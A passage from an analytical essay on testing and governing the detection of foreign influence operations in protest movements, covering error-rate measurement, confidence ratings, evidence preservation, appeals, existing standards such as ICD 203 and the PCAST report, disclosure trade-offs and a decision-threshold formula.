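Some causes may attract more foreign operations than others, so a movement's politics could be legitimate evidence for setting the base rate. If the model uses politics this way, its output should include the assumed base rate and the source of that figure, so that readers can substitute another. Otherwise the movement's politics could count against it twice, once in the base rate and again in the model's assessment of its posts.

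The swap is also difficult to carry out. Changing "Labour" to "Conservative" in a thousand posts will produce sentences that no real supporter would write, and the model may react to the strange text. Invented movements avoid this problem but are less realistic, so testers should probably use both. They should also choose events from after the model's training data ends, because the data may otherwise include what journalists eventually found out about them.

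Repeated runs measure how stable the verdict is, but ten runs on one movement still count as one movement in the sample size. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, repetition will make it look reliable.

For the planted campaigns, the testers should score separately whether the model finds the campaign's accounts and whether it avoids labelling the rest of the movement as coordinated. A model could find all 20 planted accounts in a movement of 10,000 and then report that the whole movement is a foreign operation. If the testers scored only the accounts it found, it would get full marks despite making the kind of false inference that people made about opposition to data centres.

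The company should set the model, prompt and threshold before the test and publish the results of every run. Baumann and colleagues showed that people who can choose among models and prompts after seeing the answers can get almost any conclusion they want. Meeting this requirement takes a lot of work because companies update their models often, and each update could change the error rate. Companies could rerun a smaller set of tests after minor updates and the full set after major ones.

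### Alternatives and confidence

During the Yandex episode, America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a newsletter's live tracker, gave the claim a credibility rating and described what would change it. Its scale had four steps:

- Low: no data show a drop in social media bots.
- Mixed: some independent data on posting show a drop.
- Credible: researchers confirm a drop and tie it to the strikes.
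- Confirmed: platforms tie named operations to Yandex.

On 12 October the tracker rated the claim "low". The later Ukrainian findings would arguably justify "mixed". A reader who disagrees with the rating can still see which evidence is missing, which is hard to do when a report says only that bots "probably" went quiet.

Analysts should also list the explanations they considered and say what evidence favours one over another. If the posts fit more than one explanation, as with the misspelled Pahlavi hashtag, the report should leave the question open, even though readers would probably find that unsatisfying.

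Stating the uncertainty once may not be enough. In *Gekaufte Mehrheit* (2026), Deilmann, a board member of the German campaign group Campact, concedes that nobody has shown with numbers that the Yandex strikes silenced propaganda accounts, and points out that many networks serving the Kremlin operate outside Russia. But her article uses the episode to introduce a long warning about bots, so readers may remember it as an example of what she is warning about. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026), DiResta observes that much of the apparent support for the claim came from how social media felt to people. People can easily keep those impressions after they have forgotten a caveat about the lack of proof.

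### Access, notice and appeal

Outsiders can check a finding only if they can get the data. Anyone who publicly accuses a movement of being coordinated should at least preserve the posts, publish the method and its error rates, and let independent researchers examine the accounts. Publishing the full list of accounts would often be wrong, because it could expose innocent people to harassment or arrest. Researchers could instead examine the list under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many accounts in a random sample they found to be wrongly flagged.

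A second reviewer can filter out weak cases even without full access. DiResta writes that the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent the Election Integrity Partnership 15 tips relevant to its work. The partnership did its own analysis and thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what it sent them. Three groups looked at the evidence and each could decline to act, although the tips that were not acted on may still have been true.

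The accused movement should also get a chance to respond before publication. Its organizers may be able to explain quickly why 300 people posted the same sentence. In the No Kings case, Meta could have asked the coalition whether it was using an automated tool. But many decentralized movements have no official spokesperson, so an analyst may have to contact several prominent participants and a random sample of ordinary ones.

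Notice could give real operators time to delete their accounts. Investigators can reduce this risk by saving the evidence first, and can delay notice when they have specific reasons to expect the operators to destroy it. They should not use the risk as a reason never to ask anyone.

Appeals against account suspensions need to be fast. An organizer who wins her appeal the day after a march has lost the chance to use her account during it. Platforms usually know about large protests in advance, so they could have staff on call on those days to handle these appeals.

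### What existing standards would add

Intelligence agencies, human rights investigators and forensic scientists have faced similar problems, and some of their rules would transfer well.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for analysis by US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. It also defines terms such as "likely" (55% to 80%) and "almost certain" (95% to 99%) as ranges of probability. A company that adopted these rules and wrote that a movement was "linked to" a government would have to say how probable the link was. But an analyst can follow every rule in the directive and still not know how often the underlying detector is wrong, and a probability chosen by intuition can look more precise than it is.

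The Berkeley Protocol, published by the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, covers investigations that use public online material. It explains how to save a web page, record the time and method of collection, and calculate a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes to the copy. These steps would help when a movement is accused of coordination, because platforms often delete the accounts, leaving the accuser's screenshots as the only public evidence. Following the protocol can establish that a post existed and that the saved copy has not changed, but not that two people who wrote similar posts planned them together.

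The best model for measuring errors is a 2016 report on forensic science by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The council argued that an examiner's experience cannot replace tests on samples whose true source is known. It found fingerprint comparison to be a valid method, but said that jurors should hear how often it goes wrong. The false positive rate could be as high as one in 306 according to one large study, and one in 18 according to another. The council used the upper end of the statistical range, as the calculation with 299 movements does.

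The US Justice Department declined to adopt the council's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit, and many prosecutors thought they were too strict. People who detect influence operations could make a similar complaint, and in one respect they would have better reason to. They cannot create real protest movements to test their methods on, while a forensic laboratory can make as many fingerprints of known origin as it likes. This is a good reason to accept wider margins of error for movements, but the error rate should still be measured.

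Some frameworks deal specifically with influence operations. James Pamment and Victoria Smith's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), published by two centres that work with NATO countries, divides evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual kinds. This division would make it obvious when an accusation rested only on behaviour, as most in this field do. The report also distinguishes between public, commercial and secret sources, and advises analysts to consider the legal and ethical consequences of naming someone. EU DisinfoLab's detection tree has separate branches for coordination, sources, impact and authenticity. Grégoire, who describes part of the tree, warns that no single branch is enough. Neither framework includes an estimate of how many genuine movements its users would misjudge by following it.

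Holnburger explains that Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is meant to give researchers access to public data from large platforms (paragraph 12) and allows access to internal data under certain conditions (paragraph 4). With internal data, researchers could check things that outsiders cannot, such as whether accounts shared devices. But he says the procedures are slow and designed for specific research projects, and that platforms often refuse. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

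Even if the system worked perfectly, it would be too slow for a claim like the one about Yandex, which politicians were repeating within a day. It would be more useful for building a collection of genuine movements and measuring error rates in advance. The law also reserves internal data for researchers who meet certain conditions, including independence from commercial interests, so an accused movement could not simply demand its own records.

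| Standard | What it would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | Defined probabilities and stated alternatives | Measured error rates |
| Berkeley Protocol | Evidence that others can check later | A way to tell coordination from similarity |
| PCAST report | Error rates from known cases | A supply of movements known to be genuine |
| Pamment and Smith | Separate kinds of evidence about who is responsible | Measured error rates |
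| Article 40 | Access to platforms' data | Speed, and a standard of proof |

The standards complement one another, but an organization need not adopt them all at once. I would start with the error rates. Companies can already word their findings carefully and preserve their evidence, but their customers cannot judge an alarm without knowing how often such alarms are false.

### Would disclosure help the operators?

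Platforms and security companies say that operators will use any published detail to avoid detection. They are right about some details. If a platform revealed that it identifies a network by a fault in the operators' software, the operators would quickly fix it.

The argument is weaker for detection methods that are already widely known. In TeleTwin, campaigns escaped the conventional detectors by rewording posts, spreading them over six hours and leaving out links, all of which an operator with a language model can do easily. Keeping such detection methods secret protects little. Publishing an error rate reveals even less, since knowing that a detector misjudges 3% of protest movements doesn't teach an operator how to evade it.

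Antonakaki and Ioannidis made a reasonable compromise by releasing their detectors, labels and results but withholding the campaign texts and the prompts used to write them. A platform could do something similar by publishing its tests and letting approved researchers examine the sensitive signals. Some operators would still learn something from this, which is a real drawback, but secrecy can also do harm. Because the list behind Hamilton 68 was secret, outsiders could not discover for years that it contained many ordinary Americans.

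### Would strict proof let real operations run?

Xiong and colleagues describe a trade-off between missing operations, which allows harm to grow, and making false accusations, which erodes trust. An investigator who required 300 test cases and a signed contract from a foreign ministry would miss most operations.

But the evidence needed should depend on what somebody plans to do with it. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, W the harm of acting if it is wrong, and M the harm of failing to act if it is right. Acting does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means that

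p > W ÷ (W + M)

Suppose a platform is considering briefly limiting how fast some new accounts can post, and missing an operation would be four times as harmful as slowing down genuine users. The platform should impose the limit if it is more than 20% sure that the accounts are part of an operation. If a government is considering announcing that a protest movement is a foreign campaign, and a false announcement would be 19 times as harmful as staying silent about a real campaign, it should be more than 95% sure before making the announcement. People will disagree about these weights, but few would use the same weights for both actions.

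Platforms can therefore act against an operation without proving anything about the movement around it. X could suspend 200 accounts for posing as Americans without determining whether anyone had listened to them. When a real protest has been organized through a fake page, the platform can remove the fake administrators and hand the page to the genuine ones. It can also tell users that an account they followed was fake without suggesting that their reasons for protesting were insincere.

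A platform may suspect that an operation is about to incite violence but be only 60% sure that the accounts are coordinated, and people could die if it waits for more evidence. It could reasonably restrict the accounts at once, set a deadline of a few hours for a human review, and say publicly only that it is investigating suspicious activity. If the review finds no coordination, the platform should restore the accounts and report the mistake, so that the case counts towards its published error rate.
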